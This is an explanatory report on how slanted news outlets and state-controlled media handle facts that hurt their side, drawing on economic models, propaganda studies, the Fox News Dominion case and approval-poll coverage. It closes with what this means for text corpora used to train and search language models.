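# How slanted news outlets report facts that contradict their own framing, and what this means for AI corpora

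## What slant is and what counts as an unwelcome fact

Slant is a news outlet's consistent tendency to favour one political side in its coverage. Economists, political scientists and computer scientists study it, often calling it media bias. A partisan outlet is a news organisation with a marked slant, whether or not it has ties to a party. Editors at such outlets usually play down facts that damage their side rather than omit them all. They give these facts less coverage, place them lower in the story, blame someone else for them or quote them in order to dispute them, so much of the damaging information stays in the text. This matters to developers of language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, because the models learn from news text and search it for answers.

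*Media Bias in the Marketplace* (Gentzkow, Shapiro and Stone, 2014) defines slant formally. The world is in one of two states, L or R, depending on which side the truth favours. An outlet gathers raw facts s, whose probability depends on that state, and turns them into a report n by a rule σ, so that n = σ(s). Suppose a reader believes the outlet follows a different rule, σ′. If switching from σ′ to σ tends to raise the probability this reader assigns to R, then σ is biased to the right of σ′. Slant in this sense is a property of the rule, so a single article is weak evidence of it. It is also relative, since the definition can place one outlet to the right of another but, except in special cases, supplies no neutral point from which to measure either.

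### One jobs report, two outlets

Suppose a country has a left-of-centre government. Its statistics bureau announces that employers added 20,000 jobs last month, when forecasters had expected 100,000, and that the labour force shrank by 150,000. But unemployment fell from 4.5 to 4.3 percent, and wages rose by 4 percent over the year while prices rose by 3 percent. Two invented outlets cover the announcement. The Courier favours the government, and the Sentinel favours the opposition.

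| Choice | The Courier | The Sentinel |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to cover it | One article on the day | Lead story for two days |
| Which figures to include | Unemployment, wages and the 20,000 new jobs, without the forecast | The 20,000 new jobs, the forecast, the shrinking labour force and unemployment, without wages |
| Where to put them | Unemployment in the headline, new jobs in the ninth paragraph | The missed forecast in the headline, unemployment in the eighth paragraph |
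| How to explain them | The central bank's high interest rates are slowing hiring | The government's new business tax is slowing hiring |
| Whom to cite | An economist who calls the labour market strong | An economist who calls it the worst month in years |

Every figure in both articles is correct. In *The Market for News*, Mullainathan and Shleifer (2004) imagined a similar example, in which a rise in unemployment from 6.1 to 6.3 percent is reported under two headlines, one about fears of recession and the other about a coming turnaround. The gloomy story leaves out the starting rate, so the reader cannot see how small the rise was, while the cheerful one gives the rise but not the level. Each story quotes a respectable authority and leaves out the equally respectable one who disagrees.

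The American jobs report of December 4, 2026 was similarly mixed, but with the parties reversed, because President Donald Trump is a Republican. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November where economists had expected a gain of 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026), and revisions removed another 78,000 from the previous two months. Unemployment fell from 4.1 to 4.0 percent, but this was because the workforce had shrunk by about 178,000, as Rainey (2026) explained in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*.

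Ewall-Wice (2026) opened *Trump Humiliated With Bombshell Hours After Bragging Over Jobs Market*, an article in the left-leaning Daily Beast, by calling the lost jobs "a brutal hit" for the president. She reported the fall in unemployment in her fifth paragraph and, in the same sentence, attributed it to the shrinking labour force. She then said the White House had "cherrypicked" good figures and quoted its spokesman giving them, including nearly 1.2 million private-sector jobs since Trump took office. She conceded in a subordinate clause that job growth had been much stronger in 2026 than in 2025, while her main clause said it was still well below the average of Joe Biden's last year. She left out November's gain of 13,000 manufacturing jobs, which Rainey included. Still, a reader who ignored her adjectives would learn most of the good news.

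Conservative outlets also reported the loss. At Fox Business, Revell (2026) put it in the headline, *US economy unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November*. The conservative site Townhall used a neutral headline, Bolt's *The November Jobs Report Is Here* (2026), with a summary line that begins with the job losses. Conservative and left-leaning outlets differed more in how they assigned blame. The full headline of Common Dreams' *Just in Time for Holidays, Grim Jobs Report Offers Latest Evidence* (2026) refers to Trump's "economic malpractice".

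An editor on either side could also have found a qualified economist who agreed. Rainey quoted Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics, who called the report "awesomely strong", arguing that an economy near full employment has few idle people left to hire. Heather Long, chief economist at Navy Federal, called it "shockingly bad", according to Inquisitr's *U.S. employers shed 6,000 jobs even as unemployment rate falls to 4%* (2026). The statistics bureau described payrolls as "essentially unchanged", and Newsroom America used that phrase in its headline, *US Payrolls Essentially Unchanged in November, Jobless Rate Holds at 4.0%* (2026).

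### Filtering, framing and shared copy

Coverage filtering means reporting facts that help one's own side more often than facts that hurt it, both in choosing stories and in choosing which figures go into them. The term comes from the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla. In 2020 they paid regular Fox News viewers to watch CNN for 30 days, an experiment that Picot describes in *Priority Theme Spotlight*. Kalla has stressed that CNN filters too. In the Columbia Journalism Review, he gave the example of the Abraham Accords, the 2020 agreements between Israel and several Arab states, which Fox covered about fifteen times more than CNN did.

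Framing means presenting a fact so that a particular cause, culprit or judgement seems natural. The Courier and the Sentinel framed the same 20,000 jobs differently, one by citing interest rates and the other by citing a business tax. The political scientist Robert Entman, quoted in Willamette University's *Selection and Salience (Entman)*, defined framing more broadly, as "to select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient" in order to promote a definition of the problem, a cause, a moral verdict or a remedy. By his definition, much coverage filtering would also be framing. *All Things Considered* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) separates the two, and both from agenda setting, in which the amount of coverage shapes how important the public thinks a topic is. The paper acknowledges that the categories overlap. Placement is one example, since an editor who moves a figure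 to the ninth paragraph has neither removed it nor explained it.

Slanted outlets publish some text they did not write. Wire copy is text from a news agency that many outlets publish with little change. When American employers cut 23,000 jobs in July 2026, a Florida television station ran the Associated Press' *US job market stalled in July as employers cut 23,000 jobs* (2026) under a headline that called the news a "political setback" for Trump. Jamaica Gleaner's *US job market stalled in July as employers cut 23,000 jobs* (2026) opens with the same sentence but has "political blow" in the headline. Text also moves within a media ecosystem, a set of outlets that share an audience and cite, copy and answer one another. Ten articles with the same figure may therefore all rely on one reporter's work.

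### Falsehood, misleading truth and omission

If the Courier had written that employers added 120,000 jobs, anyone with the bureau's release could have shown that this was false. "Employers are still hiring" would pass the same check but would mislead a reader who saw nothing else. The missing forecast is harder to catch because no sentence in the article is wrong or even odd. A reader needs a second text for comparison to notice the omission.

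After the 2022 school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, President Biden said that people could not buy a cannon when the Second Amendment, the constitutional right to bear arms, was passed. In the excerpts that Liu and colleagues compare, the left-leaning Washington Post includes the remark, and the right-leaning New York Post adds that fact-checkers had repeatedly declared it false. Biden's claim is false, but it is true that he made it. A report that includes the remark without the fact-checkers' verdict therefore misleads through a true sentence and an omission.

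Gentzkow and colleagues distinguish distortion from filtering. An outlet distorts when it reports something false or hides a fact it could have passed on, such as a scandal in the party it likes. It filters when it has more facts than room and must select some or sum them up coarsely. They illustrate filtering with coverage of a 2003 battle in the Iraqi city of Samarra. Only Fox News mentioned eight captured Iraqis, only the New York Times reported the anger of local people, and only the Qatari network Al Jazeera reported that the bodies at the hospital were those of civilians. Fox gave the death toll as "at least 54" and the Times gave it as "as many as 54."

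Distortion and selection are treated separately because they affect readers differently. A truthful report is always at least as useful as a distorted one, whatever decision the reader faces, but there is no such fixed ranking among different selections of facts. Somebody who wants to know the worst about a government may be better served by the Sentinel than by a balanced summary. An article with a fact missing looks the same whether the editor hid the fact or ran out of space, so "omission" here covers both.

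In 2014, Gentzkow and colleagues knew of no systematic evidence on how much slant comes from plain falsehood and how much from selection and summary, though they thought it clear that selection and summary play a large role. The blogger Scott Alexander goes further in Astral Codex Ten's *Sorry, I Still Think I Am Right About The Media*, arguing that outlets from the New York Times to the conspiracy site Infowars very rarely make facts up and instead mislead with true ones. The Times's 2001 story about secret Iraqi weapons sites accurately reported what a defector had said, but the defector was probably lying. An Infowars article suggesting that nobody died in the Sandy Hook school shooting relied on a real FBI table, which showed no murders in the town because the state police, not the local force, had handled the case.

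His argument depends on a narrow definition of making things up, which excludes any claim an outlet can attribute to a source. Readers objected that courts had awarded enormous damages against Infowars and its owner for calling the bereaved parents actors, and he answers with a different article. He also worked from examples that readers sent in or that he found by searching, so "very rarely" is an impression, not a count. He is still right that a sentence of the form "the senator says that P" can be true when P is false, and a check for invented facts will not flag it.

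Everything a reader learns from the Courier or the Sentinel is filtered evidence, which is evidence that reaches them only because someone else chose to pass it on. How much a report should change the reader's beliefs depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose the Courier prints "unemployment fell" in 90 of every 100 months in which it fell and in 1 of every 100 in which it did not. The ratio is 90. If the Courier prints "the economy is strong" in 90 of every 100 strong months and 60 of every 100 weak ones, the ratio is 1.5, and the report is very weak evidence.

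### Unwelcome to whom

An unwelcome fact is a true statement that hurts the side an outlet favours. The 20,000 new jobs are unwelcome to the Courier and welcome to the Sentinel, and the reverse is true of the fall in unemployment. This depends on which party governs, so if the opposition won the next election and the bureau published identical figures a year later, the two outlets' positions would swap.

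*Crossing the Aisle* (Zou, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses the nearest term in the research literature, "counter-partisan event", for an event that writers include to soften a story's bias or to make it acceptable to the market. This report defines an "unwelcome fact" by whom it hurts, because a writer's purpose is hard to infer from the text. Possible reasons for a slanted outlet to print such a fact include reputation and audience size, but the definition doesn't depend on them. A damaging rumour that turns out to be false is not an unwelcome fact, even if the outlet dislikes it.

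Both sides can use some facts to support their position. When the governor of Texas signed a law in 2021 banning most abortions after about six weeks, the conservative National Review and the left-leaning Guardian both reported it. Zou and colleagues marked the signing as favourable to the law in the first article and as unfavourable in the second, where the writer called the law one of the most extreme bans in the country. Both articles also quoted the governor's defence of the law, which supports the National Review's side and works against the Guardian's. A classifier that labels facts as left or right without taking the outlet and the surrounding text into account would make mistakes here. The study covers only American politics on a single left-right scale, so its labels may not apply to countries with several parties or other political divisions.

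### Partisan outlets and state-controlled media

The Courier and the Sentinel compete, so each has reason to print what the other leaves out. In Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, outlets whose readers disagree slant further apart. Their slants still tend to offset each other for a conscientious reader who follows them all, but this requires rival outlets.

A state-controlled outlet is one whose editors answer to a government that can dismiss them or forbid a story. The outlet favours that government, so weak job figures are unwelcome when they come from home but not when they come from a hostile country. Where the government controls every large outlet, nobody at home reports the facts they omit. The government may also control the statistics themselves. China's statistics bureau stopped publishing the youth unemployment rate in August 2023, after the rate had reached a record 21.3 percent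 in June, which left outlets with no new official figure to report, whatever their slant. State-controlled outlets are also more likely to invent news. Mullainathan and Shleifer remark that the Communist press did so routinely and Western newspapers only occasionally. Control comes in degrees, though. Al Jazeera, for example, takes money from Qatar's government but also competes for viewers abroad.

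### Facts and stance in a corpus

A corpus is a collection of text that developers use to train a model or that a model searches. Training begins with pretraining, a large stage in which the model learns to predict text, and continues with post-training, the later stages that shape how it answers. POLITICS, a small model that Zou and colleagues tested, had additional training on 3 million news articles. Retrieval happens after training, when a model fetches documents from a corpus to answer a question. In both cases it matters that an article carries facts and also a stance, the side it takes on a policy question. "Employers added 20,000 jobs" is a fact, and "parliament should repeal the business tax" is a stance. A model trained on the Sentinel might learn its opinion of the tax along with the figure, or learn the opinion and miss the fall in unemployment eight paragraphs down. A model that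 searches only the Courier can repeat the 20,000 figure but will not find the forecast.

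## Why slanted outlets publish facts that hurt their side

When the Courier prints the 20,000 figure, it annoys readers who like the government and gives the opposition an argument. No law requires the paper to print it. Economists have two main explanations for why it would, based on different assumptions about readers. In the first, readers want accurate news but must judge accuracy by what they already believe. In the second, readers want their beliefs confirmed.

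### Readers who want accuracy

Gentzkow and Shapiro (2005), in *Media Bias and Reputation*, a working paper that appeared in the Journal of Political Economy in 2006, assumed that outlets want a reputation for knowing the truth. The model has five steps:

1. The world is in one of two states. Say the economy is either strong or weak.
2. Excellent outlets always learn which it is. Ordinary outlets get information that is usually right but sometimes wrong.
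3. The outlet publishes a report, which an ordinary outlet may falsify.
4. Readers, who cannot see which kind of outlet they have, revise their opinion of its quality.
5. With some probability the truth comes out, and readers revise their opinion again.

An example shows how this can produce slant. Suppose the Courier's readers think there is an 80 percent chance that the economy is strong. They also think the paper is equally likely to be excellent, with information that is always right, or ordinary, with information that is right 90 percent of the time. If both kinds report honestly, an excellent paper will report a strong economy 80 percent of the time and an ordinary one 74 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1). A report of "strong" then raises the probability that the Courier is excellent from 50 to 52 percent, while a report of "weak" lowers it to 43 percent. The readers' inference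 is reasonable, because a paper that contradicts a well-founded belief is more likely to have made a mistake.

So an ordinary Courier that learns the economy is weak has a reason to report that it is strong. The risk is that readers will find out the truth. If they do, the paper's reputation will rise to 53 percent if its report was right and fall to zero if it was wrong, because an excellent paper would not have got it wrong. If the Courier starts from the same beliefs as its readers, its information makes it 69 percent sure that the economy is weak. With a 50 percent chance that the truth comes out, its reputation averages 40 percent if it reports a weak economy and 34 percent if it reports a strong one. With a 10 percent chance, the averages are 43 and 48 percent. They are equal when the chance is about 30 percent.

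Bias can arise in this model even though it may leave everyone worse off, including the outlets. Gentzkow and Shapiro predict less bias where readers get independent evidence of the truth, and they find that competition between independently owned outlets can reduce it. Independent ownership matters because an outlet has little reason to expose the errors of another outlet with the same owner.

An outlet that hides or changes an official statistic will almost certainly be caught, since anyone can look up the bureau's release. This helps explain why outlets on both sides printed the unwelcome figures in the December 2026 jobs report. But no later event will prove that the Courier should have mentioned the forecast, so the threat of exposure does much less to make outlets include context.

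### Readers who want agreement

Mullainathan and Shleifer assumed instead that readers dislike news that conflicts with their beliefs. They cite psychological research in which people remembered confirming information better and found contrary information less credible. In their model a newspaper receives data d, adds a slant s, and publishes n = d + s. A reader with belief b, who pays price P, gets utility

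U = ū − χs² − φ(n − b)² − P

Here ū is the basic value of reading the news, χ measures how much the reader dislikes slant, and φ measures how much the reader dislikes disagreement. If all readers share the belief b, a newspaper pleases them most by choosing the slant that minimises the two squared terms together, which is

s = (b − d) × φ / (χ + φ)

The published news therefore falls between the data and readers' beliefs. Suppose the Courier's readers expected 100,000 new jobs and the true number is 20,000. If they dislike slant and disagreement equally, the best report for the Courier gives the impression of 60,000 new jobs. If they dislike slant three times as much as disagreement, the best report gives the impression of 40,000. The Courier would not print either number. Slant here means the impression the whole article leaves, which the editor can adjust through the headline, the choice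 of economist and the missing forecast.

On this account, a newspaper plays down an unwelcome fact but still reports it, as long as slanting the news has some drawback. Mullainathan and Shleifer note that this drawback could come from readers or from a risk to the newspaper's own reputation, without changing their results. They also assume that the newspaper commits to its slant before it sees the data, and that readers buy it based on how much they expect to enjoy it on average. In this model, one unpleasant story does not lose a subscriber, though a policy of printing such stories might.

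The two models differ on whether competition reduces slant. In Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, neither a monopolist nor two competing newspapers would slant if readers cared only about information. When readers share a bias, a second newspaper lowers the price but doesn't reduce slant, because both papers want to please the same people. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, competition reduces slant because rival outlets bring out the truth, which readers care about.

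Both forces can operate at once. The reputation model explains why outlets reported the same figures in December 2026, and readers' preference for news that agrees with their views would explain why the outlets disagreed about whom to blame.

### Owners who want to persuade

Owners may also care how their readers vote. Gentzkow and colleagues consider a left-wing owner who earns advertising revenue from each reader and also values each reader who acts as the owner wants. The readers have no prior leaning, know how biased the outlet is, and must spend time to read it. If the outlet favoured the left whatever its reporters found, its reports would contain no information, so nobody would read them or be persuaded. Even an owner who cares a great deal about politics will therefore let some reports favour the right, and will allow more as advertising revenue per reader rises.

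Competition in this version drives bias to zero, even between two owners with the same politics, because every reader moves to whichever outlet is less biased. That result depends on readers wanting only information, so it would fail among readers like Mullainathan and Shleifer's.

### State newspapers and elections

A government that owns a newspaper has the same problem as the persuasive owner if it needs people to believe what they read. *Propaganda in Autocracies* (Carter and Carter, 2023), which draws on nearly eight million newspaper articles from 59 countries in six languages, argues that how autocrats handle this problem depends on elections. Some autocrats cannot simply rig the vote or crush opponents, perhaps because foreign donors or domestic institutions stop them, so they need some real support. In *A Theory of Autocratic Propaganda* (Carter and Carter, 2023), the chapter that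 sets out the formal model, these regimes use "honest propaganda". They admit bad news and policy failures, such as an economic crisis or high infant mortality, to gain credibility that helps them pass off more useful fictions.

Autocrats who can rely on repression have no such need. Their newspapers publish praise that everyone knows is absurd, which shows that the regime does not need its citizens' good opinion. China's People's Daily is the leading example. According to Carter and Carter's earlier essay in the Comparative Politics Newsletter (2018), the Propaganda Department banned bad news from the paper's front page in 2010. In 2017 the paper claimed that President Xi Jinping's contributions to diplomacy had "transcended 300 years of Western theory on foreign affairs."

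Carter and Carter measured tone with a program that found each mention of a country's leader or ruling party, took the ten words on either side, and used standard dictionaries to subtract the number of negative words from the number of positive ones. The program skipped foreign leaders by checking for the name of another country nearby. It counted references to the leader with nearly 85 percent accuracy. A separate measure scored the tone of whole articles about government action. Carter and Carter then compared the results with each country's Polity score, which runs from −10 for the most autocratic to 10 for the most democratic, and found that the tone was less flattering where elections were more binding.

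*The Politics of Pro-regime Propaganda* (Carter and Carter, 2023) uses the gap between Fox News's tone towards Republicans and its tone towards Democrats as a familiar scale for its scores. State newspapers in electorally constrained autocracies favour the regime by roughly that much. Where autocrats are totally unconstrained, the newspapers are about four times more pro-regime than Fox is pro-Republican. The 2018 essay, which used fewer articles, put the figure for the most repressive dictatorships at five to ten times, so the exact multiple is uncertain.

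These scores measure flattery and do not count admissions of failure. An article about infant mortality that never names the president would not enter the main measure. Because newspapers meant for foreign readers are also excluded, the data provide little evidence about outlets such as China Daily or RT, which publish much of the state-controlled news available in English.

Gabon and China provide tests over time. President Omar Bongo had ruled Gabon since 1967. After the Berlin Wall fell in November 1989, Western governments no longer needed African allies against the Soviet Union and began to attach political conditions to aid. Bongo legalised opposition parties, raised civil servants' salaries and called a National Conference, which shortened presidential terms and limited their number. The state newspaper became far more moderate. A statistical search dates the change to either March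 1990, when Bongo announced the conference, or September 1990, the month of the first multiparty legislative elections since 1967.

Carter and Carter find no such change in China, where the Communist Party did not make these reforms. Praise in the People's Daily peaked between 1966 and 1969, during the Cultural Revolution, declined under Deng Xiaoping in the 1980s, and rose again after the protests of 1989. It returned to Cultural Revolution levels just after Xi abolished term limits in 2018. They detected no moderating effect from rising incomes, better education or the internet. They also ran list experiments, which let people avoid revealing their view of a sensitive item by asking only how many items on a list they agree with. In these experiments, Chinese citizens found the propaganda threatening, not persuasive.

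In *Propaganda in Autocracies*, a review of the book, Huang (2024) accepts the correlation but doubts that elections cause the change. By 1990 Bongo faced strikes, student protests and pressure from France. A ruler that weak may have to concede both fairer elections and a softer tone in his newspaper, without either causing the other. The timing in Gabon cannot show which explanation is right, because these changes all came within months. Bongo also legalised independent newspapers in the same period, so his own paper had new rivals that could print what it left out.

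In another of the essay's examples, Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister, told state media to report some damaging information because he feared that purely good news would drive Germans to foreign broadcasts. He faced no binding elections, so competition for listeners seems to explain his decision better than a need for votes, although Carter and Carter's full model allows for alternative sources of information.

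Readers' own knowledge matters too. Huang notes the book's finding that state newspapers are more alike in foreign news than in domestic news. Most people cannot check claims about other countries against their own experience. He adds that these papers have few resources for foreign reporting and take material from international news agencies, so some of the similarity may come from shared copy.

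Conceding a failure may contribute to later protests, according to a summary by CDDRL, a research centre at Stanford University. Regimes can reduce this risk by admitting bad news without accepting responsibility for it, as Russian state television does when it blames foreign events for economic trouble. The pressure on regimes also changes as an election approaches. Carter and Carter (2023) found in *The Propagandist's Dilemma* that election propaganda in the Republic of Congo starts months before the vote, builds slowly and presents the result as uncertain. Unconstrained regimes instead wait until the days just before the election to increase their praise sharply.

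### Newsrooms, courts and rivals

In countries with a free press, some of the pressure to publish unwelcome facts comes from how outlets organise themselves. Many have separate editors and promotion standards for news reporters and opinion writers. Reporters build their careers on exclusive stories, including those that embarrass politicians the opinion pages support. The New York Times revealed in March 2015 that Hillary Clinton had used a private email account for government business, and its editorial board endorsed her for president the following year. The Wall Street Journal, whose opinion pages are conservative, revealed in January 2018 that Donald Trump's lawyer had arranged a payment to the actress Stormy Daniels. A rival would have gladly published either story.

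Defamation law adds a financial penalty, but only for some falsehoods. An American public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. In June 2017 a Times editorial wrongly linked a map from Sarah Palin's political action committee to the shooting of a congresswoman. The paper corrected it the next day, Palin sued, and juries in 2022 and 2025 found the Times not liable. The law also applies only when there is a victim who can sue, so readers misled by an article about the economy have no remedy, and there is seldom one for leaving out a fact.

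### The Arizona call and the Dominion lawsuit

These constraints held at Fox News during the 2020 election but failed within weeks. The network's decision desk, the team of analysts that projects election winners, works apart from its hosts. At 11:20 p.m. Eastern time on November 3, 2020, the desk projected that Joe Biden had won Arizona, before any other network did. Trump's campaign objected angrily, but Fox kept the projection. The Associated Press made the same call about three and a half hours later, and the other main networks waited until November 12. Biden's final margin was 10,457 votes, and some election analysts thought Fox had called the state too early, though the projection proved correct.

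Many viewers were furious, and the audience of Newsmax, a smaller conservative channel, grew quickly. Fox then gave airtime to Trump's allies Sidney Powell and Rudy Giuliani, who claimed that Dominion Voting Systems machines had switched votes to Biden. Dominion sued for $1.6 billion in March 2021, and its lawyers obtained the network's internal messages. The host Tucker Carlson had written privately that Powell was lying, and he told his viewers on November 19 that she had produced no evidence. But he had already urged fellow hosts to get the Fox reporter Jacqui Heinrich fired after she fact-checked a Trump tweet about Dominion, writing, "It's measurably hurting the company." Rupert Murdoch, the network's controlling owner, acknowledged under oath that some hosts had endorsed the false claims.

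In March 2023 a Delaware judge ruled that the statements about Dominion were false and left the question of actual malice to a jury. Fox settled in April for $787.5 million, just before opening arguments.

Both economic models fit parts of this story. Fox's analysts knew that the count would soon confirm or refute their projection, so a false one would have ruined their reputations. The claims about voting machines were harder for viewers to check, and viewers wanted to believe them. Competition from Newsmax, which was courting the same viewers by agreeing with them, made matters worse. Exposure took more than two years and a plaintiff with the money to sue. If Fox's guests had blamed unnamed officials instead of a company, there might have been no lawsuit.

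### Whether the constraint is weaker on the American right

In *Network Propaganda* (2018), Yochai Benkler, Robert Faris and Hal Roberts argued that American conservative media lacked a check that other outlets still had. They analysed millions of news stories from around the 2016 election and Trump's first year in office, along with the links between outlets and the sharing of stories on social media. They found one media ecosystem on the right, centred on Fox News and Breitbart, and another that ran from the centre to the left and included the large professional newsrooms.

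*Network Propaganda* argues that right-wing media operate in a "propaganda feedback loop". Audiences reward outlets and politicians who confirm their beliefs and abandon those who contradict them, so a correction hurts an outlet more than an error does. The rest of the media has a "reality-check dynamic". Partisan audiences there also like stories that confirm their beliefs, but they read professional outlets too, and those outlets gain by exposing one another's mistakes. Right-wing media resemble the market in Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, while the rest of the media resembles the one in Gentzkow and Shapiro's.

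One of their cases concerns Seth Rich, a Democratic Party employee murdered by an unknown attacker in 2016. In May 2017 Fox's website reported that he had been in contact with WikiLeaks, which had published the party's stolen emails. Fox retracted the article a week later, but the host Sean Hannity, who had promoted the story on air, kept his programme. A month later CNN retracted a story linking a Trump associate to a Russian investment fund, and three of its journalists resigned.

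Critics of the asymmetry can point to slow corrections elsewhere. In November 2021 the Washington Post corrected and partly removed two articles about the Steele dossier, a collection of unproven claims about Trump and Russia. The older article had been online for more than four years. In 2023 the Columbia Journalism Review published a series in which the former New York Times reporter Jeff Gerth accused leading newspapers of neglecting facts that weakened the case against Trump. If he is right, the reality check worked poorly on the story those newspapers' readers cared about most.

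It is also hard to tell whether one side spreads more false stories because it is less constrained or because more rumours are available to it. In an essay for the Comparative Politics Newsletter, the political scientist Pablo Barberá found that registered Republicans were three times more likely than Democrats to share false stories on Twitter during the 2016 campaign, but he warned that this might reflect the greater amount of misinformation about Clinton in circulation at the time. He also found that close to 20 percent of retweets about the candidates crossed ideological lines, which suggests that neither side was isolated from the other.

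The choice of groups also matters, because Benkler and his colleagues compare the right with an ecosystem that contains most of the country's professional newsrooms. Comparing Breitbart with small partisan sites on the left would probably show less difference, though they would reply that such sites have far less influence on their own side. The Arizona call is evidence that Fox had working checks in 2020, but the following weeks look very much like the feedback loop. A difference in degree seems well supported for that period, but the study covers only the United States and doesn't show whether right-leaning media elsewhere behave the same way.

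### How often outlets invent facts

If outlets suffer more when caught stating a falsehood than when caught reporting selectively, we would expect them to mislead mostly with true statements. Scott Alexander argued that they do in "The Media Very Rarely Lies" (December 2022). His follow-up at Astral Codex Ten discusses readers' counterexamples beyond the Iraqi weapons and Sandy Hook stories.

One reader cited the claim that Democrats stole the 2020 election. Alexander searched for an example and found a Fox News story reporting that Senator Rand Paul had alleged statistical fraud. Paul had said this, relying on a blog post about a sudden jump in Biden's votes in Wisconsin. The jump was real, and Alexander thinks it probably happened because Milwaukee, a heavily Democratic city, reported all its absentee ballots at once. For the claim that vaccines were killing people, he found a Daily Sceptic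 article about a poll in which 7.9 percent of respondents said that a household member had died from a Covid vaccine, while 3.5 percent said that one had died from Covid. The poll was real and produced those figures, though Alexander thinks many respondents must have misunderstood the question.

A stronger objection was that the damages against Infowars might have made it careful, so its current articles would be poor evidence of how it used to report. Alexander replied with older articles that another reader had found in the archives. In one, Infowars claimed that Barack Obama's birth certificate was a forgery because the file separated into layers in an image editor. The file does separate, but the software creates the layers when it groups parts that appear to belong together. In another, Infowars linked Justice Antonin Scalia's death to the Illuminati, a secret society that dissolved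 in the 18th century. Alexander conceded that the article's history of the Illuminati was false but said Infowars had copied it from others.

Alexander's critics in the Astral Codex Ten comments mostly object to his definition of lying. One points out that under it, an article could state "John is a murderer" with no evidence except that John seems the type, and still not count as lying. Another asks about speakers who do not care whether a statement is true. American defamation law differs from Alexander's view on this point, since reckless disregard for the truth is enough for liability.

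The Dominion case became a better test than any of these, because most of the evidence emerged after Alexander wrote. The judgments against Infowars' owner, Alex Jones, came by default after he withheld evidence, so no court held a full trial on whether he knew his claims were false. In the Dominion case, a judge examined the statements themselves and rejected Fox's defence that it had merely reported newsworthy allegations. Yet the pattern is close to the one Alexander describes. Fox's guests, rather than Fox itself, supplied the story about the machines, and some of its hosts endorsed it.

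News outlets do sometimes publish outright inventions. Jayson Blair fabricated parts of his reporting for the New York Times, which exposed him in 2003. In 2018 the German magazine Der Spiegel admitted that its star reporter Claas Relotius had made up people and scenes, including in a portrait of a small Minnesota town that had voted for Trump. Both men deceived their editors, and both publications then printed long accounts of the fraud, even though these reflected badly on them. State-controlled media can do worse without publicly accounting for it. In July 2014 Russia's Channel One broadcast a story that Ukrainian soldiers had crucified a small boy in Sloviansk, though even then it attributed the claim to a woman it presented as a witness. Reporters who looked for evidence found none.

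## Which stories get covered

An editor's first decision about an unwelcome fact is whether to report it at all. The coverage gap measures how far an outlet's decisions favour its own side:

coverage gap = P(covered | fact helps the outlet's side) − P(covered | fact hurts it)

The coverage gap is the share of helpful facts that an outlet reports minus the share of damaging facts that it reports. It is zero for an outlet that ignores politics when choosing stories and 100 percentage points for one that reports every helpful fact and no damaging ones. Editors also select facts within a story, but most studies of coverage filtering count whole stories.

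### The missing denominator

Suppose a researcher watches a partisan channel for a month and counts 40 items that help the channel's side and 10 that hurt it. The researcher can't infer heavy filtering from these counts alone, because they also depend on how many facts of each kind there were to report.

| Facts that existed | Welcome facts aired | Unwelcome facts aired | Coverage gap |
|---|---|---|---|
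| 50 welcome, 50 unwelcome | 80% | 20% | 60 points |
| 80 welcome, 20 unwelcome | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 100 welcome, 10 unwelcome | 40% | 100% | −60 points |

In the second case, the month really did go well for the channel's side. In the third, the channel aired everything that hurt its side and left out most of what helped. The broadcasts are the same in all three cases, so the researcher cannot tell from them which case is true.

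Puglisi and Snyder (2010) point out in *Newspaper Coverage of Political Scandals* that a reader who sees nothing about a subject cannot easily tell whether there was no news or the newspaper chose not to print it.

Many well-known counts of media bias don't account for how much good and bad news there was to report. Scientific American's *Going beyond Fair and Balanced* describes a count by the Center for Media and Public Affairs, an American research group, of television news statements about the presidential candidates in the late spring and early summer of 2008. The center rated 72 percent of the statements about Barack Obama as negative, against 57 percent for John McCain. Many people believed at the time that journalists were going easier on Obama. The count seems to contradict that view but doesn't refute it, because it doesn't measure how much good and bad news each candidate generated.

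It can also be hard to say whom a fact helps. Groeling and Kernell (1998), in *Is Network News Coverage of the President Biased?*, give the example of a president who sticks with an embattled nominee despite opposition in Congress. His supporters may see this as firmness, while his opponents may see it as stubbornness. The best studies of filtering therefore use narrow subjects, where researchers can list all the facts and agree on which side each one helps.

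### Presidential approval polls

Approval ratings meet both conditions. A rise is good news for the president and a fall is bad news. American television networks commission their own polls and archive the results whether or not they mention them on air, so a researcher can compare all of a network's polls with the ones it reported. Groeling and Kernell did this for the evening news on three networks from 1990 to 1995.

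| Network | Polls taken | Polls broadcast | Share broadcast |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBS | 106 | 32 | 30% |
| NBC | 64 | 43 | 67% |
| ABC | 71 | 20 | 28% |

CBS and ABC left out more than two-thirds of their own polls. Much of this had nothing to do with party. One executive told Groeling and Kernell that he would recommend not reporting a poll that showed no change. NBC and ABC were more likely to report a president's rating as it got worse, but the researchers found no significant difference between the treatment of George H. W. Bush, a Republican, and Bill Clinton, a Democrat.

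The study also tested whether the set of polls each network commissioned was itself slanted, since a network could order more polls when it expected bad results. It used Gallup's more frequent polls to estimate what results the networks would have expected. CBS nearly always ran a new poll when the president's Gallup rating had moved more than 15 points in either direction. NBC polled somewhat more often when the president was losing support, but the evidence of bias in when networks chose to poll was weak.

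A general preference for bad news can distort the coverage gap. Suppose a network airs 60 percent of falls in presidential approval and 40 percent of rises, whichever party holds the presidency. The gap is 40 − 60, or −20 points, when the network's own side is in office, and 60 − 40, or +20 points, when the other side is. The true gap is zero, because the network treats both parties alike, and only averaging the two cases gives that result. A study therefore needs data covering presidents of both parties.

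Tim Groeling's 2008 study used polls and broadcasts from January 1997 to February 2008, under Clinton and then George W. Bush, and added Fox News's programme Special Report. Scientific American gives these results for two of the networks:

| Network | Under Clinton | Under George W. Bush |
|---|---|---|
| CBS | 35% less likely to report a five-point fall than a similar rise | 33% more likely to report a five-point fall than a rise |
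| Fox News | 67% less likely to report a rise than a fall | 36% more likely to report a rise than a fall |

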